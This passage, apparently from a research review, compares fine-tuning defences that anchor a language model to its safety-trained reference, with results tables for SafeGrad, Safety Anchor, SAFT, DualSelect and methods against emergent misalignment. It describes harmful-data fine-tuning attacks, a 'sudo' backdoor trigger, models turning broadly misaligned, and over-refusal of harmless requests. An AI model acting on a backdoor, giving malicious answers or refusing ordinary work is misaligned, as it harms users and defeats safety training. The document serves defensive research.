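SafeGrad, the method that Yi and colleagues built on this measurement, changes the task gradient before each update:

1. Compute the task gradient g on a batch of the customer's examples.
2. Compute a, the gradient of the forward KL on a batch of anchor prompts.
3. If g·a is negative, replace g with g′ = g − (g·a / ‖a‖²) · a, which removes the part of g that opposes a.
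4. Update the weights by −η(g′ + λa), where η is the learning rate.

For a small step, the anchor KL changes by −η times the dot product of a and the combined gradient. With the projection, g′·a is zero, so the change is −ηλ‖a‖² and the KL never increases. Without it, the change is −η(g·a + λ‖a‖²), so the KL grows when g·a is negative and λ is too small. Suppose a = (0, 1), g = (3, −1) and λ = 0.5. The unprojected step raises the KL by 0.5η, and the projected step lowers it by 0.5η. Both steps move the first weight by the same amount, so the projection slows progress on the task only slightly.

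In real runs, the projection also removes little of the gradient. At a cosine of −0.16, the worst case Yi and colleagues measured, the projected gradient keeps 98.7% of its original length.

Close to the reference model, a KL penalty is approximately ½ΔᵀFΔ, where Δ is the total change in the weights so far and F is a matrix that describes how strongly each weight change affects the answers to the anchors. Its gradient a is therefore approximately FΔ. If the first update was Δ = −ηg, then a is approximately −ηFg, and its product with g is −η·gᵀFg, which is never positive. A task gradient that keeps pointing the same way therefore conflicts with the anchors as soon as it has changed the answers to them, and the projection stops it from changing those answers further. The projection depends only on the direction of a, so it has its full effect even when the KL and λa are small. This may be why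 raising λ from 0.5 to 100 lowered the harmful-response rate by only one point.

In the main experiment, Yi and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 examples from the sentiment task SST-2, replacing some with harmful ones. They used 100 harmful requests as anchors. The table compares the harmful-response rates of SafeGrad, ordinary fine-tuning, and SafeInstr, which adds safety examples with fixed safe answers to the training data.

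| Harmful share of the data | Ordinary fine-tuning | SafeInstr | SafeGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34.9% | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 51.0% | 16.7% | 3.9% |
| 15% | 53.0% | 24.2% | 4.3% |
| 20% | 54.1% | 32.7% | 4.4% |
| 25% | 53.8% | 37.5% | 4.2% |

Task accuracy averaged 93.7% with SafeGrad and 94.3% with ordinary fine-tuning. SafeGrad did about as well on other models, with average rates of 2.9% on Llama-3-8B and 5.8% on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 53.1% and 45.5% for ordinary fine-tuning.

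SafeGrad combines the projection with the KL loss, and one comparison partly separates their effects. With 20% harmful data, SafeInstr, which uses neither, scored 32.7%. A version of SafeGrad with the projection but with cross-entropy on safe answers instead of the KL scored 11.7%, and the full method scored 4.4%. The projection therefore seems to account for most of the improvement over SafeInstr, though SafeInstr also weights its safety examples differently. Yi and colleagues do not report KL without the projection, so their results don't show what harmful anchors achieve with a plain penalty.

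The number of anchors hardly mattered. The harmful-response rate was 4.6% with ten anchors, 3.5% with 20, 3.7% with 50, and 3.9% with either 100 or 200. With 1,000 test requests, each of these rates has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the differences could easily be noise.

### Holding one hidden state in place

*Safety Bottleneck Regularization* (SBR) uses even fewer anchors and no projection. *Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) applies the SBR penalty to the final hidden state h, the last vector the model's layers compute from the preceding text, instead of to the output probabilities. The unembedding layer then gives each token v the score h·w(v), where w(v) is a vector that fine-tuning leaves unchanged. These scores determine the probabilities.

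Lu and colleagues chose this point after testing penalties on other parts of the model. They first trained on 500 harmful examples while penalizing the distance between the current weights and the original ones. The distance was 0.90 at step 60 and 0.88 at step 600, but the harmful-response rate rose from 8% to 73% between those steps. Harmless training without the penalty moved the weights by more than 2. They also tried penalizing changes in the internal representations at all layers. The representations moved no further between steps 120 and 480, but the harmful-response rate rose from 12% to 59%.

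They also tested whether harmful training depends on particular directions in weight space. They set one half of a minimal LoRA adapter to random values, froze it and trained only the other half. All eight random settings produced harmful-response rates above 65%. The eight weight changes were almost perpendicular to one another, but this is weak evidence on its own, because random vectors in thousands of dimensions nearly always are. The stronger finding is that the model could still learn harmful answers under every random restriction.

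SBR therefore constrains the point through which every answer must pass. Before fine-tuning, the provider runs the reference model on each anchor prompt and stores the final hidden state at the last prompt token. During fine-tuning it adds the penalty

λ · (1/n) · [‖h(x₁) − h₀(x₁)‖² + … + ‖h(xₙ) − h₀(xₙ)‖²]

where h₀ is the stored state and h the current one. SBR needs only prompts, with no written answers.

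If the two hidden states are equal, the next-token probabilities are equal too, so SBR is a strict form of distribution matching for one token. It differs from KL when the reference model is very confident. Suppose there are only two possible first tokens, and the reference model gives 0.999 to a refusal and 0.001 to compliance. If fine-tuning raises the score of the compliant token by 2, its probability rises only to 0.007 and the forward KL is 0.004. If the two tokens started at 0.5 each, the same increase in score would give a KL of 0.43, about a hundred times as much. SBR's squared distance between hidden states doesn't depend on the starting probabilities, so SBR can resist early drift on a firmly refused request while the KL penalty is still close to zero.

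Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for 20 epochs on task data that was 10% harmful, with eight anchors and λ = 50. They compared SBR with the constrained fine-tuning of Qi and colleagues, which limits changes in the opening tokens of the training answers. The table gives harmful-response rates and task scores. The task score is accuracy for the first three tasks and win rate against a reference model for AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions.

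| Task | Harmful, ordinary | Harmful, constrained | Harmful, SBR | Score, ordinary | Score, constrained | Score, SBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 67.8% | 25.9% | 5.8% | 94.6 | 93.1 | 94.2 |
| AG News | 69.7% | 30.1% | 5.1% | 91.0 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| GSM8K | 71.1% | 20.7% | 5.6% | 82.8 | 88.0 | 82.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 74.2% | 23.7% | 6.2% | 43.9 | 33.6 | 45.8 |

The task scores support the idea that separate anchors interfere less. SBR stayed within a point of ordinary fine-tuning on the first three tasks. The constrained loss lowered accuracy on both classification tasks and did much worse on AlpacaEval, but it did better on GSM8K. SBR's accuracy on SST-2 fell noticeably only at λ = 200, to 92.9%.

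When the harmful share varied from 5% to 30%, SBR's harmful-response rate ranged from 4.1% to 8.2% on Llama, 5.4% to 6.5% on Qwen2.5-7B and 4.2% to 10.3% on Gemma-1.1-7B. The 10.3% rate slightly exceeds the 10% limit that the paper claims for all models.

Surprisingly, a single anchor cut the harmful-response rate on SST-2 from 67.8% to about 6%. The anchor was a request drawn at random from BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful questions and answers. Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment three times at each set size, with different random anchors each time, and concluded that the anchors' content doesn't matter. They chose eight anchors as the default because that gave the best accuracy, about 94%, and larger sets added training time without a matching benefit.

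The choice of layer mattered far more. When Lu and colleagues applied the same kind of penalty to one of Llama's 32 layers, the harmful-response rate was 76.8% at layer 2, 55.9% at layer 30, and 5.8% at layer 32. They attribute this to the layers after the constrained one, which can still rebuild a harmful answer. Guo and colleagues' finding that a compliance signal overrides refusal near the output fits this explanation. The comparison may overstate the difference, because hidden states vary in size across layers and the same λ can constrain some layers less than others.

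SBR also held up against a backdoor attack, in which the training data paired harmful requests ending in the word "sudo" with harmful answers and other harmful requests with refusals. With the trigger present, the rate was 65.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, 16.9% after constrained fine-tuning and 4.7% with SBR. This test is hard because the anchors in the listed pool contain no trigger, and the attacker's data already teach the model to refuse harmful requests without it. A model could in principle satisfy the penalty and still learn the backdoor, but in this experiment it mostly did not.

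### What the single-anchor result covers

Lu and colleagues attribute the single-anchor result to harmful requests lying close to one another. They measured the distance from the final hidden state of the anchor "How to make a homemade bomb?" to those of 100 harmful requests from the attacker's data and 100 harmless prompts. The average distance was about 2.5 for the harmful requests and 6.8 for the harmless ones. They argue that fixing the anchor's hidden state also holds nearby harmful requests in place, while harmless prompts are too far away for the penalty to affect them. After fine-tuning with SBR, the harmful requests were still close to the anchor.

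All 100 harmless prompts came from SST-2, however, and these differ from harmful questions in much more than harmfulness. They ask the model to label the sentiment of a film review, so the answer begins with a label, while a refusal usually begins with something like "I can't". The final hidden state at the end of the prompt determines the probabilities of this first token. One would therefore expect a large gap even if the model represented nothing more general about harm. A more informative comparison would use harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill weeds or pick the lock on one's own shed. If these lie near the anchor, the penalty would affect them too.

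Closeness to the anchor also doesn't guarantee protection. The penalty applies only to the anchor, so fine-tuning could in principle change the model's responses to nearby requests while leaving its responses to the anchor unchanged. The weight changes would have to separate the anchor from other harmful requests. Training on ordinary harmful examples doesn't push the model to learn that separation, which may be why one anchor was enough.

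The experiments draw on a narrow range of requests. Lu and colleagues split BeaverTails into separate parts for the attacker's data, the anchors and the 1,000 test requests. No test request is an anchor, but all three parts cover similar subjects. The listed pool of 24 anchors includes the homemade-bomb question, and the published sample of the attacker's data includes a question about the cheapest and easiest way to make a bomb. SafeGrad's harmful examples, anchors and test requests also come from BeaverTails. These results show that a few anchors can keep a model safe on similar requests, but they give little evidence about other kinds, such as long role-play prompts or requests in another language.

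The penalty also constrains only the first response token, so a user who can make the model start with harmful text bypasses that protection.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) shows how quickly fine-tuning can remove refusals at later positions. The models in its experiment had learned to refuse even after a long harmful opening. After 50 steps of fine-tuning on the harmless Alpaca instructions, their refusal rate at a depth of 100 tokens fell from 90% to 10%. The fine-tuning didn't use anchors, so the experiment doesn't show that SBR would fail in the same way, but it does show that a model can lose a behaviour that an anchor at the end of the prompt doesn't cover. Lu and colleagues state that SBR isn't a defence against jailbreaks at the time of use, and they test it only on requests without a harmful opening.

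### Searching for the worst case

A more demanding approach is to match the reference model under deliberate disturbance as well as on the unmodified anchors. *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a method called SAFT, which runs an adversarial search in each training step. The search uses projected gradient descent to look for the change, within a fixed size limit, that most increases the KL divergence from a frozen, safety-trained reference model. Training against such changes should leave the model with some margin, so that a small further movement doesn't remove its refusals. SAFT can also include a second penalty, RepAnchor, on changes in the layers that drift most.

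The experiments used only harmless training data, on code, finance and medicine. Ordinary fine-tuning and several existing defences gave these harmful-response rates:

| Method | Finance | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81% | 14% |
| Vaccine | 94% | 99% |
| SAP | 73.5% | 21.5% |
| EWC | 78.5% | 9.5% |
| RepNoise | 88.5% | 10.0% |
| SAFT with RepAnchor | 2.0% | 4.0% |

The model's rate before fine-tuning was 4.5%. On code, SAFT with RepAnchor gave a rate of 2.5%. It also solved 78% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, compared with 72% for ordinary fine-tuning.

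The failures of Vaccine and SAP support the case for supplying harmful prompts. Vaccine disturbs the model's internal representations in the direction given by the task loss, and the researchers argue that without harmful examples this pushes the model towards harmful behaviour. SAP relies on a probe that recognizes harmful content, and the probe never responds to harmless data.

SAFT is weaker evidence on anchor choice. Its abstract describes the reference model and the adversarial search but doesn't say which prompts SAFT computes the KL on, so they could be harmful requests or the harmless training examples. The headline figures also combine SAFT with RepAnchor, so they don't isolate the effect of the KL term. The paper's measurements of internal change are consistent with Lu and colleagues' argument for constraining the output. Average similarity between the activations before and after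 fine-tuning stayed above 0.988, on a scale where 1 means the same structure, even though refusals had collapsed.

### Choosing anchors to fit the task

If any harmful request works as an anchor, a provider has little reason to select them. Chen and colleagues found that selection does matter. Their method, DualSelect, starts with a pool of safety prompts with safe answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations with human preference labels. At the start of each epoch it gives every example in the pool the score

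loss on the safe answer − κ · cos(reference gradient, task gradient)

where κ is a constant. An example scores highly if the model has a high loss on its safe answer and if learning the task would make that loss worse. DualSelect keeps the top 10% of the pool. It then applies a similar test to the customer's data, preferring examples with a low loss and a gradient compatible with the selected references, until it has kept about 90% of the answer tokens. Finally it adds the average gradient of the references, multiplied by 0.2, to each task update.

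To separate the effects of the references and the task filter, Chen and colleagues kept the selected task examples fixed and changed only how they chose the references. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on REDORCA, a mixture of 90,000 ordinary instruction examples and 22,000 conversations in which people tried to provoke unsafe answers. The safety score is the average win rate over two sets of test requests, with ordinary fine-tuning at 50%.

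| How the references were chosen | Safety score |
|---|---|
| At random, once | 80.8% |
| At random, again each epoch | 81.7% |
| Highest loss, once | 82.9% |
| High loss and conflict with the task, once | 84.5% |
| High loss and agreement with the task, again each epoch | 83.9% |
| High loss and conflict with the task, again each epoch | 88.0% |

Random references and task filtering together account for 31 of the 38 points gained, and better references add the other 7. Separately, to measure distribution matching directly, Chen and colleagues computed the KL from the original model after 50 training steps on 1,024 safety prompts held out from both training and selection. Compared with training on the task alone, references selected for each task batch reduced the median KL by 0.046, and a fixed set reduced it by 0.025. Using the whole pool at once gave worse results than using a tenth of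 it.

These findings seem to conflict with Lu and colleagues' result that one random anchor was enough, but the penalties differ. SBR keeps the model close to its own earlier state, while DualSelect's main version uses cross-entropy on answers from an outside dataset. Similarly, SafeGrad's KL loss worked with ten anchors, while cross-entropy needed about 100. The choice and number of anchors may matter less when the target is the reference model's own output. The tests also used different data, models and measures, so this explanation remains a guess until someone compares the two penalties under the same conditions.

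Cross-entropy also affects which references DualSelect selects. A safe answer can have a high loss because fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals or because the answer uses wording the model would never have chosen, and the score doesn't distinguish these cases. Chen and colleagues' prompt-only variant would distinguish them because it replaces the loss with the forward KL from the original model on the bare prompt. That KL is zero wherever the model hasn't changed, so a high value always means drift. The rest of the method is the same, but Chen and colleagues present the variant as a fallback for providers without safe answers and report no results for it.

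DualSelect was also tested on harmless task data, unlike SafeGrad and SBR in their main experiments. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, the harmful-response rate was 38.4% with ordinary training and 14.6% with DualSelect, and accuracy was 79.7% and 80.2%, respectively. Safety references can therefore help even when the customer's data are unrelated to safety, although filtering the arithmetic examples may have contributed to the lower rate.

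### Over-refusal

An anchor set that contains only refused requests doesn't measure how the model responds to harmless ones. Suppose the reference model refuses an anchor with probability 0.99 and fine-tuning raises this to 0.999. If refusal and compliance are the only two outcomes, the forward KL is 0.014. If the refusal probability instead falls to 0.90, the KL is 0.071, five times as much. A change that makes the model refuse more of everything therefore incurs only a small penalty on these anchors, and there are no harmless anchors to penalize it further.

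Matching the reference model gives no initial push towards more refusals, but training on fixed refusals does. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues) links false refusals to the repetitive text of safety datasets, which pair many unsafe prompts with standard refusal templates. Token entropy was about 9.18 in safety data and 12.05 in general instruction data. If these figures are in bits, they correspond to the variety of about 580 and 4,200 equally common tokens. Pairs of adjacent tokens were also less varied in the safety data, with a diversity score of 0.048 against 0.205. A model can learn such text by producing the template too readily, including after harmless questions.

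The most useful measurements of this drawback come from Chen and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in which they counted false refusals of ordinary, harmless instructions.

| Method | Harmful answers, REDORCA | False refusals, REDORCA | Harmful answers, GSM8K | False refusals, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 52.8% | 4.7% | 38.4% | 4.3% |
| SafeInstr | 47.2% | 7.9% | 33.6% | 7.2% |
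| TOSS | 21.9% | 10.4% | 18.2% | 9.2% |
| DualSelect | 15.8% | 5.8% | 14.6% | 5.1% |

SafeInstr, which mixes in a fixed set of safety examples, raised false refusals by about three points on both datasets and lowered harmful answers by only about five. DualSelect raised false refusals by about one point and lowered harmful answers much more. Its references also have safe answers, so safety examples don't have to cause many false refusals if the method selects them well and gives them a small weight. TOSS had the highest false-refusal rate, though it adds no anchors and instead filters risky tokens out of the customer's data, so over-refusal is not specific to refusal-heavy anchors.

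These figures probably understate the problem for requests near the boundary, because ordinary instructions seldom mention weapons, drugs or self-harm. A model that has become too cautious will start by refusing harmless questions about these subjects.

Neither Yi and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues measured false refusals. SBR's win rate on AlpacaEval was two points higher than ordinary fine-tuning's, which suggests that the model hadn't started refusing general instructions on a large scale. But that test has only 105 prompts and, like Chen and colleagues' test, doesn't target the boundary between harmful and harmless requests. A provider that anchors on harmful requests would still need to know how often the model refuses harmless questions that resemble the anchors.

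### Anchors that the reference model answers badly

A penalty that holds the model to its reference also preserves the reference model's mistakes, including any harmful answers that model gives to the anchors. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation of SBR, which can preserve existing safety but can't add safety the model lacks.

Such anchors are not rare. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 7.0% of HarmBench requests harmfully before any fine-tuning. If a provider drew eight anchors at random from similar requests, there would be a 44% chance of including at least one that the model answers harmfully, and a set of 100 would include about seven.

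A bad anchor has more effect when it is the only one, because a larger set would dilute it. The three random repeats in Lu and colleagues' single-anchor test are too few to rule this problem out. If 7% of requests were bad anchors, three independent draws would include none of them 80% of the time.

Other anchors don't call for a refusal. The pool of 24 in *Safety Anchor* includes a question about the easiest way to put a suffering horse out of its misery and another about how to join a gang. A good model might answer the first by recommending a vet and the second by asking what is going on. Matching the reference model on these prompts is useful because it preserves a sensible answer, but it doesn't preserve a refusal. A provider that wants an anchor to protect refusals has to check whether the reference model refuses that prompt.

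The provider can check each candidate by sampling several answers from the reference model, since one sample may miss an occasional harmful answer, and classifying them with a guard model. It can then drop the prompts with unsafe answers, or revise those answers and train on the revised text. Dropping the prompts leaves the anchor set without the kinds of request on which the reference model is already weak. Revising the answers keeps those requests in the set, but it teaches the model new behaviour.

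## What do ordinary instructions protect when they are the anchors?

A penalty on harmful anchors grows only a little when a model starts refusing everything. A penalty on ordinary instructions, such as a request for a recipe, grows much more in that case, but a model could lose all its refusals and still match the reference model closely on these anchors. Suppose the reference model refuses a harmless question with probability 0.001. If fine-tuning raises this to 0.10, the forward KL on that question is 0.10. If fine-tuning instead lowers it to 0.00001 because the model no longer refuses anything, the KL is only 0.004.

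Ordinary prompts preserve the length, format, accuracy and tone of the reference model's everyday answers, and its willingness to help. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained models to explain their own behaviour and added a KL penalty on WildChat, a general chat dataset. On held-out transcripts, the KL from the original model was 0.03, about as much as rounding the weights from 16 bits to 4 would cause. The model also kept its ability to reason before answering, which ordinary fine-tuning degraded.

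The answers attached to the prompts matter as much as the prompts. Guo and colleagues destroyed a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on 100 Alpaca examples, so ordinary instructions paired with answers the model did not write can cause the damage that anchors are meant to prevent. *InstructReplay* (2026) avoids such answers by sampling one answer to each general instruction from the reference model before training. The penalty is the forward KL over the full vocabulary at every position of that answer. Each update uses equal numbers of these sequences and task sequences.

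When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to recover from harmful openings, they gave 80% of the loss weight to a "utility anchor", a cross-entropy loss on Alpaca instructions paired with the initial model's own answers. The model's AlpacaEval score fell from 51.8 to 49.5, and its scores on five other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points.

### Ordinary instructions against emergent misalignment

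Kaczér and colleagues compared ordinary instructions with a KL penalty on the customer's data. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrowly bad examples gives malicious or dangerous answers to unrelated questions. They trained LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in one pass over the data and repeated the core experiments on the 32B version.

Each of the four narrowly harmful datasets has 5,400 training examples. The code dataset contains Python solutions with unmarked security holes. The legal, medical and security datasets contain innocent questions answered with subtly harmful advice, written by Claude Sonnet 3.7.

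To measure broad misalignment, each model was asked 24 open-ended questions, and GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, and as incoherent if it scored below 50 for coherence. GPT-4o-mini also scored answers to 30 held-out questions from each training domain to test whether the model had learned the narrow task.

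Kaczér and colleagues want the narrow score to stay high even when the task is giving bad medical advice, because the advice stands in for any unusual behaviour that a customer might legitimately teach. A provider worried about the advice itself would prefer a low score.

They compared several defences:

- The KL penalty uses the customer's own examples as anchors, with λ = 0.1.
- LDIFS penalizes the distance between the two models' internal activations on the same examples.
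- Persona-vector steering adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training, so that the weights need not learn it.
- Inoculation prompting trains the model under an instruction to be evil, so that it ties the bad behaviour to that instruction.
- Interleaving mixes in harmless instruction examples from WildGuardMix, a mainly synthetic dataset. The number of added examples is 5% of the number of task examples by default.

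The table gives results for the 7B model. The last two columns average over the four datasets, and "selected instructions" are the best of the interleaving variants.

| Defence | Broad, code | Broad, legal | Broad, medical | Broad, security | Incoherent | Narrow task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 25.3% | 19.8% | 26.3% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| KL on the customer's data | 0.4% | 2.2% | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
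| LDIFS | 3.6% | 26.8% | 20.2% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
| Persona vector | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 1.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Random instructions | 0.6% | 2.3% | 4.4% | 1.4% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| Selected instructions | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

On the legal data, the KL penalty cut broad misalignment from 25.3% to 2.2%, but it also cut the narrow score from 22.7% to 8.7%. Selected instructions cut broad misalignment to 0.8% and left the narrow score at 21.7%.

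Most of these scores come from a single training run. Kaczér and colleagues report 2.2% broad misalignment for the KL penalty on the legal data in one place and 3.0% in another, with the same λ, so differences of a percentage point or less mean little. The drop in the narrow score is much larger, and it recurs on the 32B model, where the KL penalty cut the average narrow score from 44.4% to 18.7%.

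No value of λ gave the KL penalty both results at once. These are averages over the four datasets on the 7B model:

| λ | Broad misalignment | Narrow task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 14.9% | 36.2% |
| 0.03 | 10.7% | 34.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 19.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 0.05% | 2.3% |

The broad questions are not harmful requests, so the results concern the assistant's character and provide little evidence about its refusals. The questions also contain no hint of the training domain, and *Conditional misalignment* (2026) and *ContextLift* (2026) found that misalignment can persist when prompts do contain such hints.

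### Tasks that the reference model would get wrong

Kaczér and colleagues also tested harmless tasks. One of them, OpSwap, is a synthetic arithmetic task with four tiers. Tier 0 keeps the usual meanings of the symbols, tier 1 swaps + and ×, tier 2 also swaps − and ÷, and tier 3 gives all four symbols new meanings in a cycle. Scores are the percentage of answers that are exactly correct.

| Training | Tier 0 | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
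|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 40.8 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.0 | 30.0 | 34.3 | 37.7 |
| With 5% random instructions | 36.2 | 29.4 | 36.7 | 37.0 |
| With KL, λ = 0.1 | 48.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

On every tier with changed symbols, the model trained with the KL penalty scored exactly the same as before training. *ContextLift* found that general instruction data lowered the tier 3 score by 0.6 points, which was within the variation between random seeds.

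The penalty did no such harm on FoQA, a set of reading-comprehension questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The model scored 0% before training, 41.6% after ordinary fine-tuning, 44.6% with the KL penalty and 43.9% with 5% instructions. Five separate runs of ordinary fine-tuning averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 0.7, so the gain from KL may be real, although it was measured in only one run. *Dataset Construction for Training LLM to Learn Analog Circuit Knowledge* (2025) reports a similar gain of 2.7 points for a 32B model and suggests that a mild penalty limits overfitting to a small dataset.

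The difference between the tasks probably comes from how much probability the reference model already gives the correct answers. A FoQA answer is a phrase copied from the passage, so the reference model should give it a fair probability even if it phrases or formats its own answers differently. The reference model treats the correct OpSwap answer as wrong, so it should give that answer a low probability.

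In reinforcement learning, accuracy fell more gradually as the weight of the KL penalty increased. Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K with rewards for correct, well-formatted answers, using three seeds. Without a defence, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7%. With the KL penalty, it reached 87.7% at a weight of 0.1, 78.3% at 0.3 and 61.3% at 1, which is below the starting point. With instruction data, accuracy stayed between 88.7% and 93.7%, whatever the share. Persona-vector steering had the lowest accuracy, 38.3% at its strongest setting.

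### Why a small penalty stopped learning

The OpSwap result is puzzling because λ = 0.1 should be a light penalty. With forward KL, the per-token optimum still gives probability 0.91 to a trained token to which the reference model assigns zero probability. An OpSwap problem needs at most three calculation steps. If those steps contain three to six such tokens, the model should reproduce the whole answer with probability 0.56 to 0.75. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 30% on tier 1, so the expected score there is about 17% to 23%, not zero.

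One possible reason is the direction of the KL, which Kaczér and colleagues do not state. With reverse KL, if the reference model gives a trained token a probability of one in a million, the optimal probability for that token is 0.69, and the expected score falls to about 3% to 10%. If the reference probability were one in a hundred million, the optimum would be 0.54 and the score about 1% to 5%. Reverse KL could therefore account for much of the drop in score, but only if the reference model is extremely confident in its arithmetic.

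The scaling of the penalty could have the same effect. If the code averages the task loss over tokens but sums the KL over them, a 30-token answer effectively multiplies λ by 30. This is an easy mistake to make, since a standard option of PyTorch's KL function divides by the number of examples, not the number of tokens. With an effective λ of 3, the forward-KL optimum is 0.25, and three surprising tokens in a row have a probability of 0.016. The expected score is then below 1%.

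Evidence from a penalty with known scaling supports the same conclusion. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) used forward KL, averaged over tokens, while teaching Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct facts from recent news. The model learned about as well as with ordinary fine-tuning at λ = 0.1, and substantially worse only at 0.3 and above. The medical data, however, are evidence against simple summation. Medical advice is presumably much longer than an OpSwap answer, so a summed penalty would be larger on the medical data, yet the model kept a narrow score of 35.8%, compared with 51.7% without the penalty.

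The remaining possible explanation is optimization, but the penalty does not seem to trap the model at the start. Suppose the reference model is almost certain that the next digit is 6 and gives each other digit one chance in a million, while the new task requires a different digit. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the ten digits lowers its task loss by 11.5. At λ = 0.1, this adds a penalty of only 0.2 with forward KL or 1.0 with reverse KL. Moving away from the reference model's answer therefore lowers the total loss even before the model has learned the new rule.

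But ordinary fine-tuning reached only 30% to 38% on the changed tiers after one pass over the data. If the model learns the new rule late in the run, a penalty that slows learning slightly could keep it from learning the rule before training ends. *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues) reports that longer training with a KL penalty improved the balance between learning a task and keeping general behaviour, which fits this explanation.

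Repeating OpSwap with both KL directions, per-token averaging and a longer run would separate the three causes. Lowering λ would not fix the method in its current form, since more than half of the broad misalignment remained at λ = 0.03.

### Which instructions to add

When Kaczér and colleagues raised the amount of random instruction data added in training the 7B model from 5% to 20%, average broad misalignment fell from 2.2% to 1.2%, but incoherent answers rose from 18.5% to 29.6%. They therefore tried selecting the examples instead of sampling them at random.

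The method uses perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. It favors examples whose answers have much higher perplexity under deliberately misaligned models than under the aligned one. The misaligned models can come from earlier fine-tuning runs on other bad data, so the provider can score the pool before it sees the customer's examples.

On a logarithmic scale, the gap for an answer y to a prompt x is ln p(y|x) − ln m(y|x), divided by the number of tokens, where p is the aligned model and m a misaligned one. If p wrote the answers, the average gap before dividing by length would be the forward KL from p to m. The method would then pick the prompts on which misalignment changes the model most, where an anchor penalty has the most to correct. If the answers come from another source, the gap is only a rough guide to that change.

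Such a score probably favours refusals, because a model trained to give bad advice tends to lose them. A training mixture full of refusals would do little for the model's answers to everyday questions, and it might teach the model to refuse them. Kaczér and colleagues tested the selection with and without refusals in the pool. The table compares the variants at 5% added data, averaged over the four datasets:

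| Added examples | 7B, broad | 7B, incoherent | 32B, broad | 32B, incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 30.3% | 7.7% |
| Random | 2.2% | 18.5% | 5.2% | 7.4% |
| Selected | 2.3% | 17.0% | 11.3% | 10.5% |
| Selected, refusals removed | 1.0% | 13.4% | 4.5% | 7.7% |
| Answers by the model itself | 2.4% | 12.9% | 5.1% | 1.8% |

Selection alone did not help the 7B model, and on the 32B model it doubled broad misalignment compared with random examples. Selected examples did better than random ones only after the refusals were removed. Even then, their advantage on the 32B model was small with 5% added data, where they did better on two datasets and worse on the other two. With 20% added data they did better on all four, averaging 0.8% misalignment against 1.6% for random examples.

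Combining anchor types is risky in a small set meant to preserve a model's general character, because the refusals a provider wants from harmful anchors take the place of examples that would preserve that character better.

### Matching the model or teaching it something new

In most of these runs, the instruction examples are extra training data and not strictly anchors, because the loss is cross-entropy on the dataset's answers and doesn't involve the reference model. This loss can pull the model towards good behaviour, but also towards the style of whoever wrote the answers.

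The runs with the model's own answers are different because, as Marek and colleagues showed, cross-entropy on answers sampled from the reference model amounts, on average, to a forward KL penalty. Adding 5% of such examples corresponds to a λ of about 0.05 if the added answers are as long as the task answers.

| Method | Prompts | Answers | What the loss does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaczér and colleagues, KL | Customer's examples | Customer's | Matches the reference model |
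| Kaczér and colleagues, interleaving | General instructions | Dataset's | Teaches the dataset's answers |
| Kaczér and colleagues, own answers | General instructions | Reference model's | Matches the reference model on average |
| Azarbal and colleagues, KL | About 300 aligned examples | Dataset's | Matches the reference model |
| *InstructReplay* | General instructions | Reference model's | Matches the reference model |

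Switching to the model's own answers left broad misalignment at about the same level as random instructions had, but it improved coherence. On the 32B model, incoherent answers fell from 7.4% to 1.8% at 5% added data. At 50%, almost no answers were incoherent, compared with 9.0% for selected examples. The narrow score at 50% was 41.5%, close to the 44.4% of undefended training. On the 7B model, the gain in coherence was smaller and did not grow with more data, and 13.3% of answers were still incoherent at 50%.

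Kaczér and colleagues did not apply a KL penalty to general instructions, so their results can't show whether the penalty failed on the narrow tasks because of the KL itself or the anchors. Other work suggests that the anchors were the cause. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) used a KL loss to keep a model's behaviour unchanged outside the training domain. An earlier account of the work, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, reports that the resulting models gave bad medical advice but answered general questions normally, so a model can learn a narrow task when the penalty applies outside that task's domain.

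The result is fragile, though. Soligo and colleagues found that the broadly misaligned solution has a lower training loss than the narrow one and withstands disturbance better. Kaczér and colleagues found that a little further training without the penalty makes the narrow model broadly misaligned again. A customer who can continue training elsewhere could therefore undo the protection accidentally.

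A similar pattern appears when the penalty depends on the context instead of the subject. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) trains a behaviour under one prompt prefix and penalizes any change under the default prefix. In both models and both tasks, the behaviour stayed mostly confined to its training prefix and spread much less to prefixes not used in training.

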